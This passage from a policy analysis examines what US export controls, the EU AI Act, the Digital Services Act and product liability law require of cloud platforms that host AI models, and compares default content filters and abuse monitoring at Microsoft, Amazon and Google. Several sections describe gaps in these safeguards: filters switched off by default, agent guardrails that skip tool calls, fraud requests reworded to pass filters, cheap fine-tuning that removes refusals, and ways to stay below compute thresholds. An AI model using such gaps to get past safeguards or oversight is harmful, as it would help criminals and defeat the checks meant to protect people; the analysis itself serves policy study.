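| What the neocloud rents out | TPP | Licence under section 744.24? |
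|---|---|---|
| 700 chips in Japan to a Chinese AI developer | 11.1 million | No |
| 800 chips in Japan to the same developer | 12.6 million | Yes |
| 400 chips in Japan and 400 in a linked data centre in South Korea, to the same developer | 12.6 million | Yes |
| 5,000 chips in Japan to a Chinese online shop, for product recommendations | 79 million | No |
| 20,000 chips in Japan to an American AI developer | 316 million | No |
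| 5,000 chips in Texas to the Chinese AI developer | 79 million | Apparently not |

The rule is less clear if the Japanese data centre rents 100 chips to each of eight unrelated Chinese start-ups. Its introduction refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to supplying "companies", so a cautious operator would count all 800 chips together.

### Existing chips and existing customers

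An operator may need a licence long after its chips have arrived. If the Chinese developer in the table rents 700 chips and later asks for 100 more, the neocloud must obtain a licence before supplying them. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if the neocloud had no part in the original export. The neocloud would presumably also need a licence if a Chinese group bought one of its existing customers, so a check at the start of the contract isn't enough.

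US export law often exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. The November rule also prevents a company that knows of a restricted use from relying on this exemption by building the American chip into a foreign server.

Operators that were already above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to keep serving those customers. BIS will decide each application on its merits. Operators that continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a neocloud that has to keep buying new chips. According to a commentary on the legal website Mondaq, BIS had told genuine operators in May 2026 guidance that they could keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

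The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's current claims about the legality of earlier Chinese rentals "contestable". An operator accused over an old contract could cite the bureau's own opinions from 2009 and 2014.

### Exemptions and reports

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, are exempt because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. This exemption is harder to apply than the rest of the rule because it depends on what the chips are used for. A company such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok, both recommends videos and develops language models. If an operator rented it 5,000 chips for recommendations and it used them for a language model instead, the operator would need to classify workloads reliably or inspect the customer's code to notice.

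A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that somebody will divert them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence as long as the exporter reports the shipments, which Stan says it must do monthly. A US hyperscaler can therefore keep building in Malaysia with less paperwork than a local competitor, but it would still need a licence under section 744.24 to rent a Chinese company more than the threshold amount there.

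### Data centres inside the United States

Section 744.24 covers data centres "wherever located", but it requires a licence only when a chip is exported or moves within or between foreign countries. A chip that an American company buys and installs in Texas meets neither condition, and the rule's introduction repeatedly refers to "overseas" data centres. Unless sanctions or another rule applies, a Chinese developer could apparently still rent thousands of chips in Texas, although American authorities can inspect a data centre there or demand its records.

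The November rule would therefore probably not have covered Shenzhen University's contract. Servers in the United States were outside its scope, and if the servers were abroad, the contract was too small, because at late-2026 prices $28,000 would rent the threshold amount of B300s for less than a day.

The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap by extending export controls to remote access itself, wherever the chip is. The House passed it in early 2026 and sent it to the Senate. It was apparently still there in mid-November, when *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) mentioned a pending Senate bill. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill's supporters will have to start again. Even if it became law, the act would need working customer checks, as the article in Issues points out, because a provider cannot refuse prohibited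 customers without knowing who they are.

### Nvidia's own rules for neoclouds

Nvidia began restricting its customers before the government did. On 3 November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia was requiring cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to Stan's summary of that report, Nvidia's sales staff told cloud companies about the requirement verbally, and it applied only to new contracts. A percentage limit is a poor measure of risk, because a cloud company with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and comply, while one with 100 chips could not rent 60 to them.

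Other sellers went further after the government's rule took effect. They told neoclouds they would not supply Nvidia chips if any capacity would go to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report summarised by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. The rule allows Chinese companies to rent several hundred chips without a licence and more with one. Banning all such rentals is simpler for a seller than checking each contract, and the seller loses little revenue while other buyers are waiting.

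By the end of November Nvidia was also demanding lists of neoclouds' customers and how much capacity each one needed before allocating any chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* for this. Nvidia has not published the requirement and declined to comment on it. Faisal also cites a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply.

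A chip supplier has much more leverage over a neocloud than most regulators do, because it can refuse the next delivery without having to prove anything. It can also see the customers of many neoclouds at once, which might expose a buyer that had split its rentals among several of them. But a neocloud has no formal right of appeal against Nvidia. Nvidia also finances some neoclouds and not others, which makes the customer lists commercially valuable to it and leaves its independence open to question.

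### What the industry objects to

Cloud companies complain mainly about lost business. One told reporters that Nvidia's 51% requirement "will definitely hurt business", according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). Faisal reports that the investment bank Jefferies estimated the government's rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. Nvidia argues that the United States can win the AI race only if the rest of the world builds on American infrastructure. On this view, a Chinese company that rents American chips is at least not helping a Chinese chipmaker improve.

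Early prices suggest that the market can absorb part of the loss. Thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rule took effect, many of them meant for Chinese customers, and Asian data centres began looking for American buyers. The rental price of a B300 fell by only about 7% in a month, to $7.19 an hour. One month of prices is weak evidence about the longer term, particularly since China has threatened countermeasures.

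Morrison Foerster focus on the threshold and on how operators must add linked data centres together. They advise companies with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. This might make compliance easier to show, but it could also help an operator stay below the threshold at each site while supplying the same customer with more chips overall.

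### Nationality as a substitute for danger

The November rule settles several points that proposals for safety duties had left open. Operators can calculate its threshold from an inventory, and linked sites count together toward it. The rule traces ownership through subsidiaries to the ultimate parent, and it continues to apply after the chips have arrived. Because the threshold is based on capacity, the rule also covers customers who run models but don't train them, whom Egan and Heim's scheme would have left out.

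The government's reasons overlap with those of AI safety researchers. BIS mentions more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation. But the duty depends on where a company has its headquarters, which is a crude indicator of these dangers. A Chinese company that rents 800 chips to run a homework tutor would be covered. Corvane, the fictional start-up with 20,000 chips, would not be covered even if the holding company that owns 30% of it were Chinese, because a 30% stake would not normally make the holding company its parent. If Corvane trained a model that gives dangerous advice on pathogens, this rule would not require its provider to ask about it.

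This fits the purpose of export law, which is to keep technology from particular foreign users. Much of the discussion has had the same focus. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, considers the consequences for industry and competition with China.

A safety regulator could borrow the threshold and the checks and apply them to every customer above a certain size. It would then have to decide how providers should treat a large customer whose ownership raises no concerns. BIS can refuse a licence on foreign-policy grounds without judging the customer's model, but a safety regulator would need evidence about the model, most of which only the developer has.

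## What does European law require of a platform that hosts AI models?

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI sold or used in the EU, places most duties for a model on its developer. It assigns other duties to companies in several defined roles. "Cloud platform" is not one of these roles, so a platform has duties under the Act only when it fits one of the defined roles. The same platform may have no duties under the Act when it serves one customer and demanding duties when it serves another.

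### Roles under the AI Act

Article 3 of the AI Act defines four roles that a platform might fill. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has somebody else develop it, and markets it under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for non-private purposes. An importer is based in the EU and places on the market a system that bears the name of a company from outside the EU. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available in the EU.

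The AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. A model becomes a system when somebody adds the software people need to use it, such as a chat window. Providers can supply either, but the Act's definitions of deployer, importer and distributor mention only systems. So although a model hub distributes other organisations' weights, it is apparently not a distributor as the Act defines the term.

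Even a platform that counts as a distributor has few duties unless the system is "high-risk". This category covers listed sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. The distributor must check that a high-risk system carries the EU's conformity mark and comes with instructions. It must also hold the system back if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules. A company that only rents out chips fits none of the four roles.

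### Taking over someone else's duties

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else built. If the furniture retailer set its delivery chatbot to rank applications for warehouse jobs, it would change the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system became high-risk. The retailer would then have to manage the system's risks, document it and have it assessed. A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one. A platform that sold another firm's recruitment software as its own would therefore become the provider, although the two firms could divide the duties differently by contract.

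The original provider under the AI Act is no longer the provider of that system, but it has to help the new one. The current text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, requires it to hand over technical documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. It is exempt from these duties if it clearly states that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which a platform can do in its standard terms.

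Article 25 is most likely to affect ordinary cloud companies through its fourth paragraph. Anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with that system's AI Act provider, specifying the information, technical access and other help the AI Act provider needs to comply. A managed model service clearly supplies a model. It is less clear whether chip rental counts as a service "used" in the system. A broad reading would include it, because the system cannot run without chips. A narrower reading would not, because the paragraph is meant to pass on knowledge about the system, and a compute provider has little of that beyond its security arrangements.

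Suppliers of free and open-source tools don't need such an agreement, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. Under a literal reading of the law, Alibaba would need a written agreement with every European company that built a high-risk system on a downloaded Qwen model, including companies it had never heard of.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and made breaches of these cooperation duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. But the new entry in the list of fines covers "providers and operators", and the Act's list of operators does not include a company that is only a supplier. A compute provider might therefore be required to have a written agreement with its customer but fall outside the provision that fines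 companies for not having one.

### Duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires the provider, as the Act defines it, to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest, as an indicator, that a model is covered if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. For models above the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations, Article 55 adds duties to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

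The duty to protect a model extends to its "physical infrastructure", which often belongs to a compute provider. A developer that trains on rented chips cannot guard the building where they are kept. It must also report serious security breaches, including theft of the weights, which the compute provider might notice first. The developer therefore needs contractual promises from the provider. Heim and colleagues wanted the law to make compute providers directly responsible for this kind of security, but under the AI Act they are responsible only through their customers.

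The Act makes even less use of the host's records. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ operations, and under the guidelines it should estimate the number before the main training run begins. It may calculate the figure from its chip use, with a 30% margin of error, and nobody has to check the result with the compute provider.

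Comparing a developer's reported computing with its bill would need some care. The guidelines exclude computing used for safety tests or failed experiments, but include computing used to generate private training data, even data the developer later discards. If the bill shows 3 × 10²⁵ operations and 70% went into tests and failed experiments, the developer can honestly report 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

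Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a recall and impose fines. The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### When a hosted model is on the market

A developer's duties begin when it places a model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time in the course of business. The guidelines list several ways of doing so, including a cloud computing service, an API and an upload to a public hub. If a developer uploads its model to a repository that another company runs, the guidelines treat the developer, not that company, as the provider under the AI Act. The guidelines give no such example for a managed model service, but the same logic probably applies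 if the developer offers its model there under its own name.

A developer outside Europe can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU market. If another company builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU, then under the guidelines that company counts as the AI Act provider of the model itself. A platform with a large catalogue could become a provider this way without expecting to. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, for example, withholds rights from companies based in the EU but allows people there to use products that contain the models. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that is a clear exclusion.

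Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some duties if the licence is truly free and the model poses no systemic risk. They need not write the documentation or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. A licence does not qualify if it requires large companies to pay or allows only research.

The conditions also affect how a hub may control downloads. A developer may require identity checks for safety reasons, provided they do not unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin. But the guidelines treat collecting personal data as a condition of access like charging a price, unless the data is used only for the model's security. A developer that also uses its download form to build a marketing list could therefore lose its exemption.

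A developer can offer an optional paid version of a model without losing the exemption, as long as anyone can also download the weights for free. The developer loses the exemption if the model is available only on its own paid service.

### The one-third test

A company that changes somebody else's model becomes the AI Act provider of the changed version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, the European Commission treats a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

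Consider a fictional open-weight model called Heron, with 70 billion weights, which a developer in Singapore trained on 14 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of this is about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the output of roughly 1,900 chips running for a month at the speed assumed in earlier examples. A platform that fine-tunes Heron on legal documents might use 50 chips for a month, or about 5 × 10²² operations. That is less than 1% of the computation used to train the original model, so the platform is far below the one-third limit.

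The limit is lower if the platform, or anyone else fine-tuning Heron, doesn't know how much computing went into the model and can't estimate it, perhaps because the developer never published the number of tokens. For a model without systemic risk, the limit then becomes a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², which is one-sixtieth of the earlier limit. The same month of fine-tuning would now make the platform an AI Act provider.

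The amount of computing used to modify a model is also a poor measure of some dangerous changes. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests can take a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it originally. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so a regulator could still argue that such a change significantly raises the risk, but a platform that relied on the guidelines would have a good defence. The European Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit at present.

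Many managed services let customers fine-tune a model by uploading their own examples while the platform keeps the weights. Either the customer or the platform may count as the modifier, depending on the case. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would favor treating the platform as the modifier, but the customer chooses the data and the purpose.

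### One model in four situations

Heron's developer placed the model on the EU market by publishing its weights on a hub under a free licence, so the developer is the model's provider under the AI Act. A cloud platform could handle Heron in four ways.

| What the platform does | Is it an AI Act provider? | Its main duties under the AI Act | What lawyers could dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents chips to a customer who runs Heron | No | None directly; perhaps a written agreement if the customer builds a high-risk system | Whether chip rental is a "service used" in the system |
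| Runs Heron and sells access under the developer's name | Not of the model | A written agreement with customers who build high-risk systems | Whether filters and a chat window turn the service into the platform's own AI system |
| Sells the same service under its own brand | Of any complete system it sells; unclear for the model | Transparency and, if the system is high-risk, the full set of duties | Whether rebranding a model is enough |
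| Fine-tunes Heron and sells the result | Of the model, if it passes the one-third test | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary for its own changes | Who modified the model, and whether a small change can be significant |

In the rental case, the customer has nearly all the duties. That works reasonably well for the furniture retailer, but the fraud gang already ignores criminal law, and the Act adds little to it.

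Offering the model as a managed service under the developer's name changes the platform's obligations little, even though the platform now handles every prompt. Heron was already on the market, so the platform is not placing it there, and the Act has no role for a distributor of models. The platform's position is different if it sells a complete system. A bare API is probably not one, but many services include a test page where visitors can chat with the model. The AI Act provider of such a system must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine, and that generated text and images carry a mark that software can detect.

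Rebranding is the hardest case. Suppose the platform sells Heron as "Nimbus". The platform neither developed the model nor had it developed, so on a literal reading of the AI Act it is not the model's provider. Article 25 has a rule for companies that put their name on somebody else's product, but it covers only high-risk systems, which suggests that legislators chose not to extend it to models. However, general EU product law has long treated a firm that sells a ready-made product under its own name as the manufacturer, and the guidelines rely on that law's official handbook. A customer who sees only the name Nimbus would also have trouble finding the developer in Singapore.

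If the platform fine-tunes Heron enough to pass the one-third test, its duties cover only the modification. It has to describe its own changes and data, but does not have to describe how the developer trained the original. The platform would not get the open-source exemption if it sold the new version only through its paid service.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 25 is in the same part of the Act, so its duties will not apply to platforms until December 2027 at the earliest.

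| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Detectable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
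| Ban on systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The ban is the clearest safety duty the Act can now place on a platform. It covers systems built for this purpose, and also ordinary image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the AI Act provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. EU legislators listed filters, refusal training, usage restrictions and abuse detection as possible measures. They added that companies that keep control of their systems, for example through a platform or web interface, could also track and report misuse. A cloud company that sells an image generator under its own brand has to meet this standard, but one that only rents chips to the maker of a "nudification" app does not, because it neither markets nor uses the app.

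The Omnibus also makes the AI Office the exclusive supervisor of most AI systems built by the same corporate group that developed the underlying model. National authorities generally supervise the rest. The AI Office would normally supervise a Google chatbot built on Google's own Gemini model, for example, while a national authority would normally supervise a similar Google chatbot built on an open-weight Qwen model.

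### Illegal content and the Digital Services Act

The AI Act does not change the liability rules for online hosts. Those rules are in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024 and lists cloud computing as an example of hosting. A host is not liable for illegal information that a customer stores with it as long as the host doesn't know about it. Once it knows, it keeps this protection only if it quickly removes the information or blocks access to it. Section 230 in the United States has no such condition.

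Every host must offer a way to report illegal content (known as "notice and action"). A host is treated as knowing about the content if a careful company could recognise from the report, without a detailed legal examination, that it is illegal. When the host removes something or suspends a customer, it normally has to give reasons. Companies that publish their customers' material, as model hubs do, must also handle complaints and cooperate with independent dispute bodies, unless they are very small. This gives hub users some of the protection that critics of platform power say American law lacks. Compute providers normally have to give their customers reasons too, but they don't have to offer a complaints procedure.

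The DSA also requires a host to tell the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information that suggests a crime threatening somebody's life or safety. In a similar emergency, the US Stored Communications Act only permits a provider to disclose what it knows.

Governments cannot require hosts to monitor everything they store or look for signs of illegal activity, but a court can order a host to deal with a specific item. A host that searches voluntarily does not automatically lose its protection. The fraud gang's provider does not have to look for scam messages, but it must act if a victim's lawyer sends convincing proof that the messages are on its servers.

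These rules are hard to apply to AI models. A general-purpose model is not illegal just because criminals use it, so a report that fraudsters use Heron would not oblige a hub to delete it. The case for keeping up an application built to undress people in photographs is weaker now that the ban has taken effect. For managed model services, the protection covers information that customers provide, and it is unclear, as with Section 230, whether that includes a model's answers.

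Data protection law narrows the hosting exemption further. In *Russmedia* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that an online marketplace could not use the exemption to escape its duties under the GDPR after somebody posted a false sexual advertisement about a woman. The court said the marketplace should have checked such advertisements before publishing them. A compute provider differs from the marketplace because it processes data on its customers' instructions. A hub that publishes a model trained to imitate a particular person might be closer to the marketplace.

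### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

Unlike the DSA's exemption, the revised Product Liability Directive gives victims a right to compensation. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI systems and software used through the cloud. Manufacturers must pay for the harm their defective products cause, even if they were not careless. If the technology is so complex that a victim would have excessive difficulty proving that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either once the victim has shown it is likely.

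Suppose the furniture retailer's chatbot tells a customer to remove a sofa stain by mixing bleach with an ammonia cleaner, and the fumes injure the customer. The retailer is probably the manufacturer, because it put the chatbot into use under its own name. A managed model service could also be liable as the maker of a defective component, and the customer could then claim the full amount from either company. A platform that sold the whole chatbot under its own brand would also count as a manufacturer, because the directive includes anyone who presents itself as one by putting its name on a product. The directive is much clearer on this point than the AI Act.

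The directive also covers some companies that only distribute products. If a victim cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor has one month to name one or to name its own supplier, or it becomes liable itself. This gives a platform that sells software from an obscure foreign developer a financial reason to find out who that developer is. It is uncertain whether the rule applies to a hub. The hub could argue that it is merely a host, and it is not settled that a file of weights is software. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

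Compute providers face little risk of liability under the directive. A cloud service could count as part of a product if the product cannot work without it, but the provider would be liable only if its own service was defective, for instance if an outage disabled a medical device. The directive also does not help the pensioners whom the fraud gang cheats, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data, but not the loss of savings.

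A separate proposal on AI liability would have made it easier to sue over carelessness and might have filled part of this gap, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Claims based on a platform's carelessness therefore still depend on national law.

### A cloud law without safety duties

The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is specifically for cloud companies, but it aims to increase computing capacity and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market. The proposal would speed up permits for data centres and sort cloud services for the public sector into four levels of independence from foreign control. According to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), the proposal was still going through the legislative process in mid-November.

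None of the main measures in the EU Cloud and AI Development Act would oblige a platform to check AI customers or monitor for misuse. Some could make foreign oversight schemes harder to apply. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains that, from the second level upwards, a foreign-controlled provider would need measures to avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls. An American hyperscaler would struggle to do this while complying with the November export rule, which may require it to refuse a Chinese customer in a European data centre.

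The proposal also treats the power to disconnect customers as a danger, since a decision in another country could interrupt essential European services. Advocates of platform duties want to use the same power as a safeguard. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect the law's design to largely preserve the status quo.

### Is there a gap at the hosting layer?

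The argument for leaving hosts out of the AI Act is that the developer decides how to train a model and the deployer decides what to use it for, while a company that rents out chips decides neither. A general duty to monitor customers would also conflict with the Digital Services Act and expose trade secrets. A platform has more duties if it modifies a high-risk system or sells one under its own name. Contracts pass some duties on to the remaining suppliers. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the result as a "distributed yet coordinated governance system", in which information has to flow along the supply chain.

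This works less well when the companies with duties are out of reach. Suppose somebody has retrained Heron to help with fraud. The original developer is in Singapore, and the exemption for open-weight models means it needs no representative in the EU. The person who retrained the model used far too little computing power to count as a provider under the AI Act, and the gang that deploys it is in hiding. The Act gives no duties to the cloud company that runs the model, even though it may be the only business in the chain with a European address.

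EU law has dealt with a similar problem in physical goods. When Europeans began ordering directly from sellers on other continents, there was often no importer to hold responsible, so legislators gave some duties to the warehouse companies that pack and dispatch the parcels. A warehouse does not know whether a toaster is safe either, but it can keep the paperwork, answer the authorities and stop shipping a toaster they have found to be dangerous.

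The comparison supports modest duties more than ambitious ones, and it suggests that the larger gap in the law is in managed model services. A compute provider is like a warehouse storing sealed boxes, but a service that runs an open-weight model handles each prompt and answer. The AI Act still gives that service few duties if it leaves the developer's name on the model. A company's duties depend more on whose name is on the model and how much computing went into modifying it than on what the company can see or stop.

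The DSA's ban on general monitoring would not prevent legislators from requiring identity checks, because an identity check is not monitoring. The DSA already requires online marketplaces to collect traders' names, addresses, identity documents and payment details, and to make an effort to verify them, before the traders may sell to consumers. During the negotiations, campaigners wanted a similar rule for hosting companies and other intermediaries, but the final law applies it only to marketplaces. Neither the DSA nor the AI Act requires a compute provider to identify its customers, even when a customer rents 20,000 chips.

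## Which safeguards are switched on when a cloud platform serves a model?

Unlike a compute provider, a managed model service can stop a single harmful message. Its two main tools are content filters and abuse monitoring. A content filter is a separate model that scores text for things such as violence and blocks text that scores too high. Abuse monitoring looks for misuse across many requests, and sometimes employees read the messages. Microsoft, Amazon and Google largely decide for themselves how much of this to switch on, and their settings are very different.

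### Three sets of defaults

Microsoft's defaults are the strictest of the three. The models it sells directly, including OpenAI's, have filters on by default for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm in prompts and answers. Microsoft grades text as safe, low, medium or high, and blocks medium and high. A violent scene in a novel is usually low, instructions for attacking somebody are medium, and terrorist recruitment is high. Other default checks look for attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules and for copyrighted text or code in its answers. Microsoft trained and tested the four main filters on eight languages, and warns that their quality may vary in others.

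Customers can relax these filters so that they block only high-severity text. Switching them off requires Microsoft's approval, and only customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply. One table in Microsoft's documentation lists the "low" threshold as the least restrictive, although it blocks the most because it flags everything from low severity upwards. An administrator who relied on that table could loosen a filter while trying to tighten it.

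Google's Gemini models have four adjustable filters, which cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Google Cloud leaves all four off by default. Fixed filters still block child sexual abuse material and some personal information, and otherwise Google relies on Gemini's own training. Google Cloud concedes that motivated attackers may get past these defaults. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the "off" setting returns no safety data, so a customer who never turns the filters on does not learn what the filters would have caught.

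On Amazon Bedrock, customers have to build their own filter, which AWS calls a guardrail. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six categories to filter: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. *Control*, a page by the cloud-management software company Turbot, says the AWS console suggests medium strength for the first five and high strength for prompt attacks. Customers see these suggestions only when they create a guardrail. Without one, they still have the model's own training and a check by Amazon that rejects and reports known child abuse images.

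| | Microsoft Foundry, models sold by Microsoft | Amazon Bedrock | Google, Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable harm filters at the start | On, from medium severity | None until the customer creates a guardrail | Off |
| Who can weaken them? | The customer, down to high severity only; Microsoft must approve switching them off | The customer | The customer |
| Usual storage for abuse monitoring | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, but none for many models | Up to 90 days, for suspicious prompts only |
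| Who escapes human review? | Customers whom Microsoft has approved | Users of models whose developers do not require it | Customers with a negotiated master agreement |

Large companies can set stricter rules for themselves. Microsoft lets administrators set minimum filters for all the models in a subscription, and AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* describes a similar control for a whole organisation. These controls suit a bank with a security department, but the furniture retailer may have nobody who knows they exist.

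An AI agent built in Foundry can have its own guardrail, which completely replaces the one on the underlying model. If the agent's guardrail does not cover tool calls, the service does not check what the agent sends to other software or what comes back. A company could therefore filter its chatbot's conversations while an agent using the same model exchanged unfiltered data with a payment system.

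### Which models miss out?

Microsoft's default filters apply to models that Microsoft sells directly. Claude is a "Non-Microsoft Product", so the filters do not cover it, although Anthropic adds its own safeguards. Microsoft also says it has used its responsible-AI standards to test the models it sells directly, but not Anthropic's models or open models from Hugging Face.

Some open-weight models have had weaker protection than OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, which covers the older version of Foundry, describes a medium filter for text from catalogue models and a stricter one for images. Customers could switch this filter off without applying for permission. If they called the model through an interface other than the standard one, the filter did not run unless they added it. Microsoft could also charge separately for filtering, which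 gave customers a small financial reason to do without it.

The platform's filter matters most for these models. Anthropic can run classifiers alongside Claude wherever it operates the model, but Alibaba has no such control over Qwen. If the customer switches off the filter, the model's own training is the only remaining safeguard against it answering a harmful prompt.

### One request from the fraud gang

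Suppose the fraud gang opens a Foundry account with a false identity and asks an OpenAI model to write a letter from a bank urging an elderly customer to confirm her account details. Microsoft's input filter checks the request first. Nothing in it is hateful, violent or sexual, and fraud is not one of the default categories, so the request probably passes. The check for attempts to trick the model also finds nothing, because the gang has asked straightforwardly.

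The model may still refuse, especially if the gang mentions that the letter is a scam. If the gang calls it a routine security notice, the model lacks the context Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about, which it would need to tell the scam from similar letters that real banks send. The output filter then checks the finished letter for much the same kinds of harm as the input filter, and lets it through.

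Abuse monitoring has a better chance because it looks for recurring behaviour. Several hundred letters that differ only in the pensioner's name might trigger it. Microsoft may then sample the account's prompts and answers. An AI model reviews the sample, and employees look at it if necessary. Employees can open only messages that the system has flagged or that belong to a suspicious pattern.

If Microsoft confirms the abuse, it emails the customer and usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem, unless the abuse is severe or keeps recurring. It can then suspend or close the account. The gang could open another account with another stolen identity, so monitoring won't keep it out for long unless checks on new customers catch the false identity.

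On Bedrock or Google, with the adjustable filters at their defaults, fewer safeguards would apply to the letter. A guardrail with the misconduct category switched on might catch an openly fraudulent request, but the gang controls its own account and has no reason to create such a guardrail. Adjustable filters protect a well-meaning deployer from its users, but do little against a malicious deployer unless the platform can refuse to switch them off, as Microsoft can.

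If the gang had asked for a death threat, Microsoft's first filter would probably have blocked it and returned an error naming the category of harmful content. Default filters are much better at recognising text that is harmful in itself than text whose harm depends on who receives it.

The abuser could also be one of the retailer's shoppers. Microsoft can send the retailer a list of users who seem to be misusing its chatbot, but Microsoft says this relies on the retailer including user information in its requests. Without that information, Microsoft sees ordinary questions about sofas and abusive requests as coming from a single customer, the retailer.

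### How long platforms keep messages, and who reads them

Microsoft keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse, as Singh (2025) explained on the company's support forum in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*. Customers approved for "modified abuse monitoring" are exempt from this storage and from human review. Automated checks may continue, and if they find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review again to avoid later restrictions.

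Google normally stores prompts only after an automated classifier flags them as suspicious. Google Cloud can keep these prompts for up to 90 days, and its employees may read them. Customers who have negotiated a master agreement with Google are exempt from this logging by default. For the version of Gemini 4 Argon labeled "Cyber Permissive", Google may log all prompts and answers and store them in the customer's own environment for up to 30 days. Even then, customers with a master agreement are exempt from human review by default.

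According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, Amazon changed the AWS terms in June 2026 so that AWS can store Bedrock prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect violations of its own rules or a developer's. The new terms also allow AWS to look at suspected child abuse material before reporting it. Whether AWS stores anything else depends mainly on the model. If a model permits zero retention, AWS stores nothing for abuse monitoring, even when the customer's settings would allow it.

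At Microsoft and Google, exemptions tend to go to larger or better-connected customers. Microsoft's exemption requires an application, and a customer with an account team is easier to vet than an anonymous one. But a master agreement with Google is a commercial contract and does not by itself show that a customer's use of AI is safe.

Trusted customers can also lose control of their accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some recent misuse involved stolen enterprise credentials. It also argues that checking each conversation and immediately discarding it misses attacks spread over several sessions and accounts. This is the strongest argument for keeping messages for a while, and it applies to trusted customers, such as banks, as much as to unknown ones.

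### Special conditions for the strongest models

The most capable models of 2026 come with extra conditions because they could help with serious cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic calls some of its models "Covered Models", which carry additional rules on retention, safety review and access wherever customers buy them (AWS, 2026). On Bedrock, Claude Fable 5.2 now comes under the same storage and review terms as Fable 5 and 5.1.

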